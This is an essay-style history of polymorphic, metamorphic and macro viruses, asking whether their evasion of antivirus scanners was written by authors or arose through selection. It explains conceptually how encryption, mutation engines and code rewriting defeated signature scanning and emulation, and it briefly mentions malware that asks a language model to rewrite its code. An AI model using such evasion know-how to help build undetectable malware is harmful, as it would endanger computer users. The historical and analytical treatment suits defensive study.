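# Polymorphic, metamorphic and language-model-driven malware, and whether its self-protection is engineered or selected

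## How scanners recognise malware, and what would count as selected protection

Polymorphic and metamorphic malware is malicious software whose code changes from one copy to the next while its effects stay the same. The changes are meant to evade antivirus scanners, which have traditionally recognised malware by patterns in its code. Virus authors first used plain encryption, then in the early 1990s turned to components such as the Mutation Engine, which made the code of every copy look different. By 2025, a few samples, including PROMPTFLUX, contained requests to a language model to rewrite their code.

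Malware authors usually write this kind of protection deliberately, but it could also build up unintentionally if copies differ, scanners remove the ones they recognise, and the surviving copies pass on whatever hid them. Biological viruses become resistant to drugs in this way. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) asked whether computer viruses could do the same. They thought it feasible, but as far as they knew, people had engineered all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs created in 2007.

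### Viruses, worms and droppers

The common names for malware mostly describe how it gets from one machine to another. The 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a virus as malware that replicates by inserting copies of itself into other programs or data files. A virus often needs the user to do something, such as open a file, before it runs. A macro virus infects documents, using the small programming language that a word processor or spreadsheet provides for automating tasks. A worm also replicates, but it is a complete program that needs no host file and usually runs without the user's help. A Trojan horse does not replicate. It looks harmless but hides a malicious purpose, and it often delivers other tools to the machine. Security analysts call a program a dropper if its main job is to install other malware.

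NIST put little weight on these categories, because many if not most attacks by then combined several of them and incident handlers followed largely the same procedure for all. But whether a program replicates matters a good deal to the question of selection. A virus or worm copies itself, so it has something like offspring, while a dropper has none. If a dropper looks different on every victim's machine, the attacker or one of the attacker's tools changed it, and any inheritance has to pass through that tool.

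### Signatures, emulation and behaviour

A simple virus attaches an exact copy of itself to each file it infects. Symantec's white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) describes how scanners can detect such a virus by searching every file for a sequence of bytes that occurs in it, called a signature. A match can also identify the virus, which helps with repairing the file. But the method works only on malware that an analyst has already seen, and it fails as soon as the chosen bytes change.

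Encryption changes the bytes that signatures match. An encrypted virus stores its body in scrambled form, together with a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles it when the infected program starts. Scanner makers responded with emulation, which works because the virus has to decrypt itself before it can run normally. The scanner runs the suspect file in a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. Once the decryptor has unscrambled the body, the scanner searches the simulated memory for ordinary signatures.

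The difficulty is deciding how long to emulate each file, because a scanner that takes hours per file is useless and one that stops early may do so before enough of the body is readable. Symantec's white paper describes scanners that gave every file a 10% initial probability of infection, raised or lowered it as the program behaved more or less like a virus, and kept emulating while it stayed above zero. Striker, the product that the paper promoted, instead held a profile of each known polymorphic virus and stopped once the program's behaviour matched none of them.

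Behaviour-based detection compares what a program does, in an emulator or on the live system, with a library of actions typical of malware, rather than searching for particular bytes. Rewriting the code doesn't affect the result as long as the program does the same things. False alarms are a drawback, because legitimate programs also write to disk, change settings and open network connections. Antivirus makers usually design their products to avoid false alarms, as Iliopoulos and colleagues remark, and this limits how strict a behavioural rule can be.

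### The ladder of self-change

*Hunting For Metamorphic*, a 2001 Symantec paper by Ször and Ferrie, describes self-changing viruses roughly in order of how much of the code differs between copies. To illustrate with arithmetic instead of code, suppose a censor confiscates every slip of paper bearing the sum 7 + 5, and a writer wants to get slips past the censor that still come to 12.

Encryption is the easiest way to hide a signature. The writer raises every digit by one and puts an instruction in front, so that the slip reads "lower each digit by 1: 8 + 6". This removes the signature 7 + 5, but the instruction is the same on every slip, so the censor can look for that instead. Cascade, one of the first DOS viruses to use encryption, consisted of a constant decryptor followed by an encrypted body. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) describes viruses that use one key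 for all the files they infect, while Symantec describes a key that changes with each infection (the next slip might read "lower each digit by 2: 9 + 7"). Either way, the decryptor stays essentially constant, and scanners can recognise it.

An oligomorphic virus has a limited stock of decryptors and uses different ones in different copies, much as one copy of a note might say "lower each digit by 1" and another "take 1 from each digit". Win95/Memorial, an early Windows example, could build 96 decryptors. A scanner could in principle hold a signature for each, but most products decrypted the virus and looked for its constant body. Even so, some products Ször and Ferrie tested missed some copies.

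A polymorphic virus has a practically unlimited supply of decryptors because it carries a mutation engine that composes a new one for every infection. For example, "raise each digit by 3, then lower it by 4" does the same work as "lower each digit by 1". The engine and the body are both encrypted. Some engines can produce billions of decryptors, according to Symantec, but the body is the same every time. An emulator can expose it by running the decryptor, much as a censor who follows the instruction on scratch paper will always arrive at 7 + 5. Ször and Ferrie's test for a traditional polymorphic virus is whether an analyst can take a snapshot of the completely decrypted body at some moment while the virus runs.

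A complex metamorphic virus has no such moment, because it rewrites its body instead of encrypting it and so needs no decryptor. Its versions are like slips that read 5 + 7, 6 + 6, 15 − 3 and 3 × 4, which have no figure in common but all come to 12. A censor who works out every sum can still catch them, but will also confiscate innocent slips that come to 12. Similarly, a behavioural rule can still catch the rewritten virus, but will also flag harmless programs that behave the same way.

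The number of forms a virus can take is a poor guide to where it ranks on this scale. BadBoy, a DOS virus, shuffled the order of its eight subroutines, which allows 8! = 40,320 arrangements. Win32/Ghost, discovered in May 2000, shuffled ten, which allows 3,628,800. Ször and Ferrie point out that search strings can still find both, because the subroutines themselves do not change.

Techniques from encryption to metamorphism change the form of the code but not its behaviour. Iliopoulos and colleagues call changes of form "cryptic variation" and changes of behaviour "functional variation". They argue that malware needs functional variation before some copies can out-reproduce others. This is open to dispute, since signature scanners remove some copies and miss others because of their form.

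### Engineered and selected protection

Self-protection is engineered if it exists because an author wrote it. The Conficker worm, which infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, had been programmed to block their connections to security websites. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) concluded in *Conficker C Analysis* that the worm's developers were following the defenders' efforts and writing countermeasures in response. Self-protection is selected if it exists because detection removed the copies without it while the copies with it multiplied.

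Engineered and selected protection can be hard to tell apart from a collection of samples alone. In both cases, later versions are better protected than earlier ones, and the improvement follows some action by the defenders. The two differ in how that improvement comes about, and biology has a standard description of the process that selection requires.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and the differences in reproductive success are heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, then offers two formulations of his own. For malware, it is more practical to use Lewontin's 1985 wording of heredity, reproduced in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*,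 which says that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Analysts can look for this resemblance by comparing samples, which is much easier than counting each sample's descendants.

Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and allowed that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, so his scheme does not exclude computer programs. It also does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Iliopoulos and colleagues, who apply the same three-part scheme to malware, write of competition over limited resources, but on Lewontin's account two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use undergo selection if they divide at different speeds. He also recalls Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against the drought. Detection pressure, the removal of recognised copies by scanners and other defences,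 is closer to the drought, because a scanner can wipe out one variant of a worm and leave another even if the two do not compete for the same machines.

Lewontin reports an experiment in which protection arose without a designer. The biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed a copying enzyme with the building blocks of RNA and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The molecule multiplied, with occasional copying errors, one of which produced a mutant that resisted a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the inhibitor present, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute. Over 41 minutes with the inhibitor, the original therefore doubles ten times and the mutant 20.5 times, so the ratio of mutant to original grows about 1,450-fold. Without the inhibitor the ratio stays the same, so the resistance is selected for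 only when the inhibitor is present.

According to the selected effects theory, which the philosopher Garson defended and extended in 2024, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. For example, the function of a zebra's stripes is to keep biting flies away, because stripes did so in the past and striped zebras left more young. Function in this sense depends on a trait's history, not its present abilities. If two pieces of code hide a virus equally well, hiding might therefore be the selected function of one, while the other hides the virus only because a programmer meant it to.

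### Four questions to put to each case

The first question in applying Lewontin's conditions to a piece of malware is what varies between copies. It may be the decryptor, the whole body, the behaviour, or only the encryption key. What varies determines which defence could treat two copies differently. A signature may match one copy and miss the other because their bytes differ. A behavioural rule applies equally to every copy that does the same thing, as Iliopoulos and colleagues stress, so it can remove all of them.

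Selection can change which forms of a virus are common only if copies inherit their parent's form. In an invented example, a virus has two equally common forms, and a scanner removes half the copies of one and none of the other. If every copy keeps its parent's form, the ratio of the undetected form to the other doubles each generation and reaches about a thousand to one after ten. If an engine instead picks each copy's form at random, regardless of the parent's, the survivors' offspring are again half one form and half the other, however long the scanner keeps removing copies. Real engines may come close to this random choice or go beyond it, since Ször and Ferrie note that metamorphic viruses usually avoid producing copies that closely resemble the parent. Copies of such a virus inherit the engine, which someone wrote, but not their parent's particular form.

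Scanners are only one possible cause of differential reproduction among malware variants. A copy broken by a bad mutation leaves no descendants even on a machine without antivirus software, and this kind of selection favours programs that run, whether or not they are well hidden. An attacker may also test variants in private and release only those that pass, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Garson accepts that a selection process involving somebody's choices can still give a trait a function, so such breeding is not ruled out by definition, but the breeder is then partly responsible for the trait.

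Removal without reproduction is a harder case. Soft rocks on a beach wear away sooner than hard ones, leaving only the hard rocks, but nobody would say that their hardness has the function of resisting the sea. Critics of Garson use this example to argue that functions require copying. He replies that some things that never reproduce can still acquire functions, such as neurons that outlast their neighbours because of what they do, and he tries to define functions in a way that excludes the rocks. For malware, the stricter view that functions require copying is safer. If an attacker makes a batch of droppers one by one and scanners then remove some of them, the droppers that remain are like the hard rocks. They are harder to detect than the average of the original batch, but they have no offspring to inherit this trait.

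The last question is whether any protective trait appeared that nobody wrote. This matters because a case could satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions and still involve only engineered traits. If one virus family has an encryption engine and another has none, scanners may drive the second to extinction while the first spreads. That is selection between families, but the engine was still written by the virus's author. A stronger case would need a trait that was absent from the original program, entered by accident or through some automatic process, and made its carriers harder to detect. The trait would also have to be inherited, because a corruption that hides one copy but isn't passed on protects only that copy.

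## The Mutation Engine and the first polymorphic viruses

Mark Washburn wrote the first polymorphic virus, 1260, in 1990. Kaspersky's *Year 1990* recounts that he started from Vienna, a simple virus whose code Ralf Burger had published in a book, and added self-encryption like Cascade's. Unlike Cascade, 1260 varied its decryptor as well as the encryption of its body. Washburn wrote several related viruses that year, including V2P6.

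These viruses left scanner makers with almost nothing to search for. *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a chapter of the virus history by the antivirus firm Dr. Solomon Software, puts the longest possible search string at two bytes for the first few of them and one byte for V2P6. A search string for an ordinary virus might have 24 bytes. Two bytes can take only 65,536 values, so in random data a given pair turns up about once every 64 kilobytes, and a scanner that searched for it would constantly flag innocent files. Makers instead had to write an algorithm to decide whether a file began with one of the possible decryptors. Many vendors had been relying on search strings that others had extracted, and two years later many products still could not detect Washburn's viruses.

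The protection did little to help 1260 spread. According to *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, from the same history, Washburn's viruses were not infectious enough because he had based them on Vienna. The first polymorphic virus to have a major impact on users was Tequila, in April 1991. Its Swiss author had not meant to release it, but a friend stole a copy and planted it on the master disks of the friend's father, who sold shareware. How widely a virus spread was therefore a poor guide to how well it hid. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) named a different virus, Flip, as the first polymorphic one, perhaps because so few people had encountered 1260.

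### Dark Avenger's engine

Washburn published his source code, but other authors mostly took the idea and wrote their own versions. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, estimated that virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine. A Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger, and whose real name Western researchers did not know, spared them this work by giving away his own engine.

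Yetiser (1992), in *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, describes the Mutation Engine, or MtE, as a module of a little over two kilobytes that a virus writer could link into a virus and call whenever the virus made a copy. It came with documentation, a sample random number generator and a small demonstration virus named Dedicated. Virus writers still needed to know assembly language, as Virus Bulletin (1992) pointed out, but they did not need to understand how the engine worked. Dark Avenger uploaded the package to several bulletin boards, the dial-up services on which computer users then exchanged files. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reports that he listed a telephone number for technical support, although nobody answered it. He told an interviewer that the engine was "far from perfect" but good enough to show the idea.

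Accounts differ on when the engine was released. An introduction added later to Yetiser's report gives 1991, but documents from the time point to the first weeks of 1992. On 10 February 1992 Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian antivirus researcher at the University of Hamburg, wrote to the mailing list Virus-L that the "long-rumored" engine was real, that he had a copy, and that it was circulating on several boards where people traded viruses. 40Hex (1992), a virus writers' magazine, reprinted his message. Pogue, which The Christian Science Monitor calls the first virus to use the engine, had appeared in January. Dr. Solomon's chapter for the year, *1992 Michelangelo*, also dates the engine to January. The earlier rumours may explain the 1991 date.

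### One copying cycle

The copying cycle begins when somebody starts an infected program. Symantec and Nachenberg describe much the same sequence:

1. The decryptor runs first. It unscrambles the body of the virus, together with the mutation engine stored alongside it, and then passes control to the virus.
2. The virus finds another program to infect and makes a copy of its body and the engine in memory.
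3. The engine draws random numbers. From these it sets a key and composes a new decryptor, along with an encryption routine to match.
4. The encryption routine scrambles the copy.
5. The virus attaches the scrambled copy and the new decryptor to the program it is infecting.

Nachenberg illustrates the effect of the key by shifting letters along the alphabet. A key of 1 turns the word VIRUS into WJSVT, and a key of 2 turns it into XKTWU. The two results have no pair of adjacent letters in common, although both decrypt to the same word.

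Most decryptors in older encrypted viruses contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, usually enough for a signature. The Mutation Engine changes the decryptor along with the key, so no such stretch occurs in every copy. A search string can include wildcards, which match any byte, but Yetiser found the engine's output too variable even for those. The decryptor's length also varies, so a scanner cannot rely on finding particular bytes at fixed positions.

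The body under the encryption stays constant because the engine never alters it. Each decryptor has to restore exactly the bytes that the encryption scrambled, or the virus will not run. An engine could in principle have made random changes to the body too, but Nachenberg explains why this would have failed. Most mutations in biological viruses are also harmful, but those viruses produce so many offspring that some mutants succeed. A computer virus with a random change would most likely crash the program it had infected, which would alert the user and stop it from spreading. He concluded that the polymorphic viruses of his day "do not mutate at all" and that their engines only simulate mutation. (Metamorphic viruses, which do rewrite the body, also follow rules that an author has written.)

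In the terms of the previous section, this makes the protection engineered. The decryptors differ at random, but they work because Dark Avenger wrote rules that produce working decryptors. Yetiser thought the engine always generated correct code. Ross Greenberg, who developed the scanner Virx, disagreed on Virus-L. He wrote that in some of his 10,000 test files the decryptor led straight to an exit, so the original program never ran. Even if he was right, the failures were few enough that the engine could keep supplying viruses with new forms.

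### Detectors written for the engine

Defenders first responded with detectors written specifically for the Mutation Engine. Analysts studied the engine and many samples of its output, looked for features that its decryptors tended to share, and wrote programs to test files for those features. According to Dr. Solomon's history, the better laboratories did this in two stages. They quickly shipped a detector that found 90% to 99% of copies, then worked on one that found them all.

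Bontchev measured the results at Hamburg by running scanners on roughly 9,470 copies that the engine had produced. He published these figures in VIRUS-L Digest (1992), in a message dated 5 June:

| Scanner | Copies missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
| SCAN 89B | 4 | 0.04% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |
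| Digital Dispatch's MtE detector | 0 | 0% |

Two products could detect the engine's output without a miss about four months after Bontchev confirmed that the engine existed. FindVirus went from 744 misses to one within weeks. The Digital Dispatch program's developer told Bontchev that he had analysed the engine completely and based the detector on what the engine could generate.

Bontchev failed every scanner that missed even one copy, and objected when a bulletin advertised SCAN's four misses as 99.95% effectiveness. He argued that recognising 90% of all known viruses may be acceptable, but a scanner that misses some forms of a particular virus does not detect that virus. The practical reason, according to Virus Bulletin, is that a single missed file can eventually re-infect every suitable file on the machine. Virus Bulletin also reported a more relaxed view, that detecting 99% of copies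 is adequate because even a few detections alert the owner, who can then delete every program and restore clean copies. This works only if the owner also replaces the files that the scanner passed as clean.

Small tests could miss the rare failures that worried Bontchev. Yetiser generated 1,000 copies each of Dedicated and Pogue. SCAN 91 and F-PROT 2.04 recognised every copy of Dedicated, but correctly identified only 93.5% and 93.6% of the copies of Pogue. They reported nearly all the others as another virus, and F-PROT missed three. Yetiser's own detector found all 2,000. But a scanner that misses 4 copies in 9,468, as SCAN 89B did, has about a two-in-three chance of missing none in a test of 1,000, so a perfect score in a test that size is weak evidence of reliability.

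Fridrik Skulason, the author of F-PROT and technical editor of Virus Bulletin, later ran his scanner on slightly more than a million files encrypted by the engine. The test took about 12 hours, and F-PROT missed none. If a million random samples produce no misses, we can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about three in a million. Even with a rate that low, an engine with billions of possible decryptors might have thousands that the scanner would not recognise. Virus Bulletin accepted that the test could not guarantee complete detection.

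### Emulation

Detectors of this kind did not work on other engines. Each new detector required a trained analyst and a lot of programming, and many slowed the scanner down. They also raised false alarms, because the output of a complex engine can look much like part of a legitimate program. Symantec reported that researchers had identified 50 engines by 1996, 13 of which were in circulation among ordinary users.

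Emulation avoided the need to recognise decryptors. The scanner lets the virus decrypt itself in a simulated computer and, at regular intervals, searches the memory that the program has changed for the virus's body. A match also identifies the virus. One signature is enough for all copies, including those with decryptors nobody has seen before.

Nachenberg, of Symantec, estimated that emulation cut the time to add detection of a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. Since a complex engine took weeks or months to write, defenders now had less work to do than virus writers.

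Nachenberg wrote in January 1997 that several companies had added emulation to their scanners over the previous two years. That dates its spread to around 1995 and 1996, some three or four years after the Mutation Engine, though individual makers may well have used it earlier. In the meantime, products without good methods for detecting polymorphic viruses did badly. In a *Comparative Review* of scanners from some time after May 1994, Microsoft Anti-Virus detected 91.3% of a standard set of viruses but only 9.7% of a polymorphic set. The reviewers attributed some of the misses to the product's age.

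One limit of emulation was the time it took. Nachenberg compared deciding when to stop emulating a file to Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever finish and which no program can solve in every case. He also warned that some classes of polymorphic virus evaded emulation altogether and might be no harder to write than the ones it caught. Antivirus makers still had to write separate detectors for these. But in 2001 Ször and Ferrie reported that most polymorphic viruses were "considered boring", and that bugs often kept new ones from spreading at all.

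### What a copy inherits

A virus that uses the Mutation Engine passes on its body and the engine but not its decryptor, because the engine uses random numbers to generate a new decryptor for each copy. If one copy's decryptor escapes a scanner, its offspring are therefore no more likely to escape than other copies.

Yetiser checked something close to this by comparing the descendants of encrypted and unencrypted copies. In about 5.5% of copies, the engine left the virus unencrypted and produced a decryptor that decrypted nothing. These copies still worked, and their engine produced encrypted offspring. Yetiser found a negligible difference between the descendants of the two groups, though he gave no figures. The comparison covers only one trait, but that trait matters most for an ordinary signature, which can match an unencrypted body directly. If a scanner removed every unencrypted copy,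 the encrypted survivors would still produce unencrypted offspring about 5.5% of the time, and repeating the removal would not reduce that share.

Ször and Ferrie point out that if a scanner misses 10% of copies and the owner keeps replacing the detected files from backups, the share of programs carrying undetected copies can nevertheless build up to 100%. On a machine with 1,000 infected programs, the first scan misses 100. If these re-infect the 900 restored programs, the next scan misses another 90, for a total of 190. After ten scans the total is about 650, and after 44 it is about 990.

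The surviving copies accumulate because the scanner misses them, but they do not pass on their concealment the way microbes pass on drug resistance. If one of them infects a new machine, the same scanner will still recognise about 90% of the copies made there.

One exception to this lack of inheritance is the random number generator, which was separate from the engine and could be replaced by a virus author. Yetiser suspected that the generator affected how often the engine left a virus unencrypted. If so, two viruses with the same engine but different generators could tend to produce different forms, and their copies would inherit those tendencies. Selection could favour one virus over the other, though a programmer would have written both generators.

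Viruses that change their decryptors only occasionally, which analysts call slow, are a clearer exception. Ször and Ferrie warn that slow viruses with a small stock of decryptors are impossible to detect reliably without careful manual analysis. Most copies of a slow virus keep the parent's decryptor, so a form that a scanner misses can multiply for some generations before the virus changes it. A small stock alone does not have this effect. If a virus picks one of 96 decryptors at random for each copy, a copy has about a 1 in 96 chance of matching its parent, the same as its chance of matching any unrelated copy.

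Each virus passed the engine to its copies unchanged, so Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus firm Certus, could detect these viruses by looking for signs of the engine instead of the virus it was hiding. When a new one called Cryptlab appeared in 1992, Virus Bulletin expected programs that already detected the engine to catch it without trouble. *1992 Michelangelo* reports that virus writers soon noticed that a scanner able to detect one such virus could fairly easily detect them all, and it counts only a dozen or two viruses that ever used the engine. The engine therefore stayed rare at least as much because virus writers chose not to use it as because scanners removed the copies that had it.

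## Macro viruses and other malware that varied by accident

Nachenberg's claim that a random change would most likely crash a computer virus was true of most viruses written in machine code, but not of macro viruses, which appeared around 1995. Macro viruses ran inside Microsoft Word and Excel documents, and Word macros could still run after a surprising amount of damage. In the three-part series *Macro Viruses*, Muttik (1999) named accidental corruption as the main source of new macro viruses between 1997 and 1998.

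Iliopoulos and colleagues collected several such accidents. A corrupted copy of CIH, a Windows 95 virus, escaped most scanners and could still replicate. An error in Word produced thousands of macro-virus variants. A virus called Pinfi infected worms, and security products did not always recognise the combinations. No author planned this variation, and copies could pass it on, so these cases come closer to Lewontin's conditions than the Mutation Engine does. With one partial exception, however, they lack evidence that the changed copies spread further than their parents.

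### Copying errors in Word

A macro virus typically starts when a user opens an infected document. Word automatically runs one of the virus's macros, which copies all of them into the global template, a file that Word loads every time it starts. The virus then copies itself from the template into other documents. Muttik discovered that Word 6.0's copying routines were faulty, so any read or write error had unpredictable effects on the new macro. If a user removed a floppy disk while Word was copying a virus from it, parts of the copy could be corrupt, and Word gave no warning.

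The virus Npad had about 200 variants by 1999, and according to Muttik all but the original came from such errors. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, Chess counted more than 70 variants, nearly all of them also caused by corruption. He wrote that about half of Npad's 100 lines were payload, the part of a virus that does something other than spread. The payload rarely ran, so damage to it seldom mattered.

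Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives more general reasons why macro viruses survived damage. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so a corrupted line had no effect until Word reached it. Many virus writers had also included an instruction to continue after an error, which made Word skip broken lines and resume at the next valid one. Replication needed only a few lines. If three lines out of 100 do the copying and Word skips any broken line, an error in one random line leaves the virus able to spread 97% of the time.

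Many viruses also contained spare copies of those few lines. Virus writers who wanted their code to spread whenever the user saved or opened a file often pasted the same copying code into several macros, which Bontchev attributed more to laziness than to foresight. The virus could then keep working if one macro was damaged or missing. Iliopoulos and colleagues write that a single intact copying command was enough.

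Unlike the Mutation Engine's decryptors, this damage is heritable, because a macro virus copies its macros as they are, including any garbled lines. A scanner that misses a variant because of a garbled line will probably miss that variant's offspring too.

Machine code has fewer places where damage is harmless, but it has some. Chess mentions Frodo, a virus with a bug that occasionally corrupted its own payload. The damaged copies spread normally but only froze the computer when they tried to overwrite part of the hard disk. The corruption in the CIH variant also fell in nonessential code and left replication intact. Iliopoulos and colleagues present their accidental cases as functional variation, but the CIH case looks more like a change of form.

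### Lost, borrowed and merged macros

Word's macro language copied macros by name, so viruses could exchange parts. If two viruses on one machine had a macro with the same name, the first virus's macro could overwrite the second's, and the second virus would then copy that macro along with the rest of its own. Muttik calls this mating and reports that such mixtures "replicate happily". For example, some variants of the Showoff virus contain a macro that Chess traced to another virus, Rapi.

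A virus could also pick up macros from legitimate software. Microsoft had released a set of macros called ScanProt to remove Concept, the first macro virus, and Muttik knew of many viruses that had picked up a ScanProt macro. Cebu was especially likely to do so because its author had written a loop that copied every macro in a document, apparently assuming that only the virus's own would be there. One of Bontchev's customers suspected an infection, installed ScanProt, and ended up with ScanProt's macros in documents all over his machine. In later samples, antivirus macros had overwritten two of Cebu's four original macros and a third was missing, yet the set still replicated.

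In Office 97, which stored macro code in units called modules, two viruses could merge inside a single module. Muttik describes three outcomes. If both viruses used the same function name, they could stop working. If they used different names, they could spread together, for example if one infected when a document opened and the other when it closed. They could also form a mixture that behaved differently depending on which virus did the copying, and that might lose parts until it no longer replicated.

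Other variants arose when a virus lost some of its macros. Rapi had a bug that made it fail to copy some of its macros when the user saved a document in one particular way. The smaller set still replicated, but it soon lost more macros and became a third form, the only one that reliably produced copies resembling itself.

Users and antivirus programs also removed macros. The Johnny virus included a macro that contained only a comment from its author. Chess points out that a user who noticed and deleted it would create a new form of the virus, which would cause problems for any scanner that relied on that macro.

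Bontchev found that many scanners could accidentally create a new virus while removing an old one. Suppose a virus called Dzt infects a machine that already has Concept, and replaces one of Concept's macros with its own macro of the same name. A scanner that recognises Concept but not Dzt finds part of Concept and deletes every macro with one of Concept's names, including the one from Dzt. This leaves Dzt's other macro, which can replicate by itself.

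### How many variants there were

Virus Bulletin's *A Word in Your Ear* dates the thousandth Word macro virus to 20 June 1997, based on a list kept at the University of Hamburg. Muttik put the number of macro viruses at about 5,000 in September 1999. The increase of around 4,000 is large enough to include the thousands of corrupted variants that Iliopoulos and colleagues mention, but they don't explain how they arrived at their figure.

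The total also depends on what counts as a new virus. Bontchev counted every different set of macros that could replicate, even if one set was part of another. By that rule, one corruption in Rapi's payload macro added three viruses to the list, because the damaged version could lose macros in the same two steps as the original. He made an exception for the CAP virus, whose macro sets varied so much that he thought it "plain silly" to treat each as a separate variant.

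Office 97 complicated the count further, because it translated old macros into its new language. The spacing of the translated code could depend on a setting on the user's machine, so one virus could come out in several forms. Bontchev advised scanner makers to ignore spacing, but that made some previously distinct viruses identical, including three variants of Wazzu.

Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, took the opposite view, that "all new variants so far found have been human designed". He was explaining why the output of mutation engines should not count as new variants. His data covered 8,530 families and major variants, mainly from a Symantec list of threats that the company considered important enough to name. The statement may be true of most of those, but it is wrong in general, because Muttik, Chess and Bontchev had all examined macro viruses that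 nobody designed.

### Viruses that infected worms

A worm is an executable file, so a virus that infects executable files may infect any worm on the same machine. When the worm sends out copies of itself, the virus goes with it. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that the virus Pinfi spread this way, and that the combination helped both programs survive. They add that a worm may go unnoticed after an antivirus program has removed the virus from it.

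Botezatu (2012), in *Virus infects worm by mistake*, describes how a worm infected by a virus could escape detection after disinfection. In rare cases, the disinfected file works as before but differs slightly from the original worm, so a signature for the original may not match it. She calls this scenario hypothetical and names no worm that escaped this way.

Botezatu wrote for the antivirus company Bitdefender, which found 40,000 such combinations in a pool of 10 million infected files in early January 2012. In one of them, Rimecud, a worm that spread through file-sharing programs, USB devices and instant messages, carried a virus called Virtob. Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) applied the same 0.4% rate to an estimated 65 million malware samples worldwide, which gives 260,000 combinations.

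That extrapolation assumes that the pool was typical of all malware. The original count is limited because it measures files rather than spread. A worm that picked up Virtob on one machine and never left that machine counts the same as one that carried the virus through a hundred machines. The news article *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) also remarked that the company seemed to have no evidence that the combinations did more damage than the two programs would separately on the same computer.

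According to the article, a virus could plausibly travel further on a worm than alone. Botezatu notes that some viruses cannot move between computers on their own, so a worm could help them greatly. But this advantage comes from transport, so even if the combinations multiplied faster than the viruses or worms alone, that would not show that detection had selected for them.

### Escape and spread

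Whether a corrupted copy escaped depended partly on how the scanner identified viruses. Chess recommended looking for the code that a virus needs in order to spread, since a copy damaged there would usually be harmless. Bontchev wanted scanners to check every unchanging part of a virus, because removing the wrong variant could destroy the user's document. Such a scanner might detect a new variant but not attempt a repair until the manufacturer had examined a sample, so the variant could survive for a while even after it was detected.

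Chess used Dzt to explain how selection could act on accidental changes. Each of its two macros can spread without the other. Suppose a widely used scanner recognises only one of them. The full virus begins to die out, but if an accident destroys the recognised macro on some machine, the remaining one can spread undetected until the scanner's makers add detection for it. In another example, a virus displays a silly message every March, which prompts its victims to install antivirus software. An innocent macro with the same name then overwrites the one that displays the message, and the strain without the message survives longer. Both are thought experiments in which a virus gains a protective trait that nobody wrote. Chess expected deliberately written viruses to remain the most significant ones.

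CAP comes somewhat closer to an observed case. It spread around the world within weeks, and Bontchev thought one reason was that most antivirus products had trouble with its variable set of macros and could not remove it properly for months. Some of that variation was accidental, because a quirk of Word let CAP pick up foreign macros even though its author had tried to prevent this. But the author also designed CAP to create extra macros in non-English versions of Word, with names that depended on the language. Bontchev does not separate the two effects, and he gives other reasons for CAP's success, including that it worked in every language version of Word.

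The best evidence of a missed variant spreading comes from Melissa, a macro virus that had spread worldwide by email in March 1999. In January 2001 it reappeared in a document called Anniv.doc. Accountancy Age's *New Melissa virus strikes in Europe* cites the antivirus company Sophos, which said a Mac user had apparently saved an infected file in the new Office 2001 and sent it to a colleague with a Windows version of Office. The virus still ran, but several scanners could not read the new file format. F-Secure, another antivirus company, called this form Melissa.W but did not consider it a truly new version. By 19 January F-Secure had received dozens of infection reports, and the rate was rising. Symantec counted more than 1,000 infections at more than ten sites, according to InternetNews' *New Melissa Virus Starting to Spread*.

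The Melissa.W outbreak was smaller than the original one. *Melissa variant spreads via Office 2001 for Mac* (Jackson, 2001) quotes a Sophos consultant who said it was "not an epidemic by any means". But the original was new to every scanner in March 1999. It would be fairer to compare Melissa.W with ordinary Windows copies of Melissa in January 2001, which scanners had been detecting for almost two years. Melissa.W may well have spread more than those copies, but none of these companies published figures for both.

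Melissa.W's Mac format was also only partly heritable. Melissa mailed out the infected document that the user had open, so Anniv.doc stayed in Mac format as it passed from one recipient to the next. If the virus infected another document on a Windows machine, though, Word would presumably save that document in the usual format, which scanners could read.

Macro viruses had little time to accumulate such accidents. Muttik reported that corruption was already very rare in Office 97, where most new variants came from users who edited a virus by hand, sometimes to try to disable it. According to Smith, macro viruses were no longer a major source of malware by 2006, because of better scanners and changes to Office, including a prompt before macros could run. The prompt applied to any macro, so evading scanners did not help a variant get past it.

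## Zmist and Simile: viruses that rewrote their whole body

Copies of a polymorphic virus all have the same body once an emulator decrypts them, whereas the body of a metamorphic virus differs from copy to copy. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates the first metamorphic viruses to 1997. One of them contained its own source code and a compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run. Each time the virus ran, it added useless instructions to the source, shuffled the order and compiled a new version. Win32/Apparition, which Ször and Ferrie describe, also carried its source but looked for a compiler on the victim's machine.

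Apparition never became a major problem. Zmist and Simile, the two viruses that Beaucamps considers highly advanced, rewrote their machine code directly, without needing a compiler, and usually encrypted the result.

### Zmist

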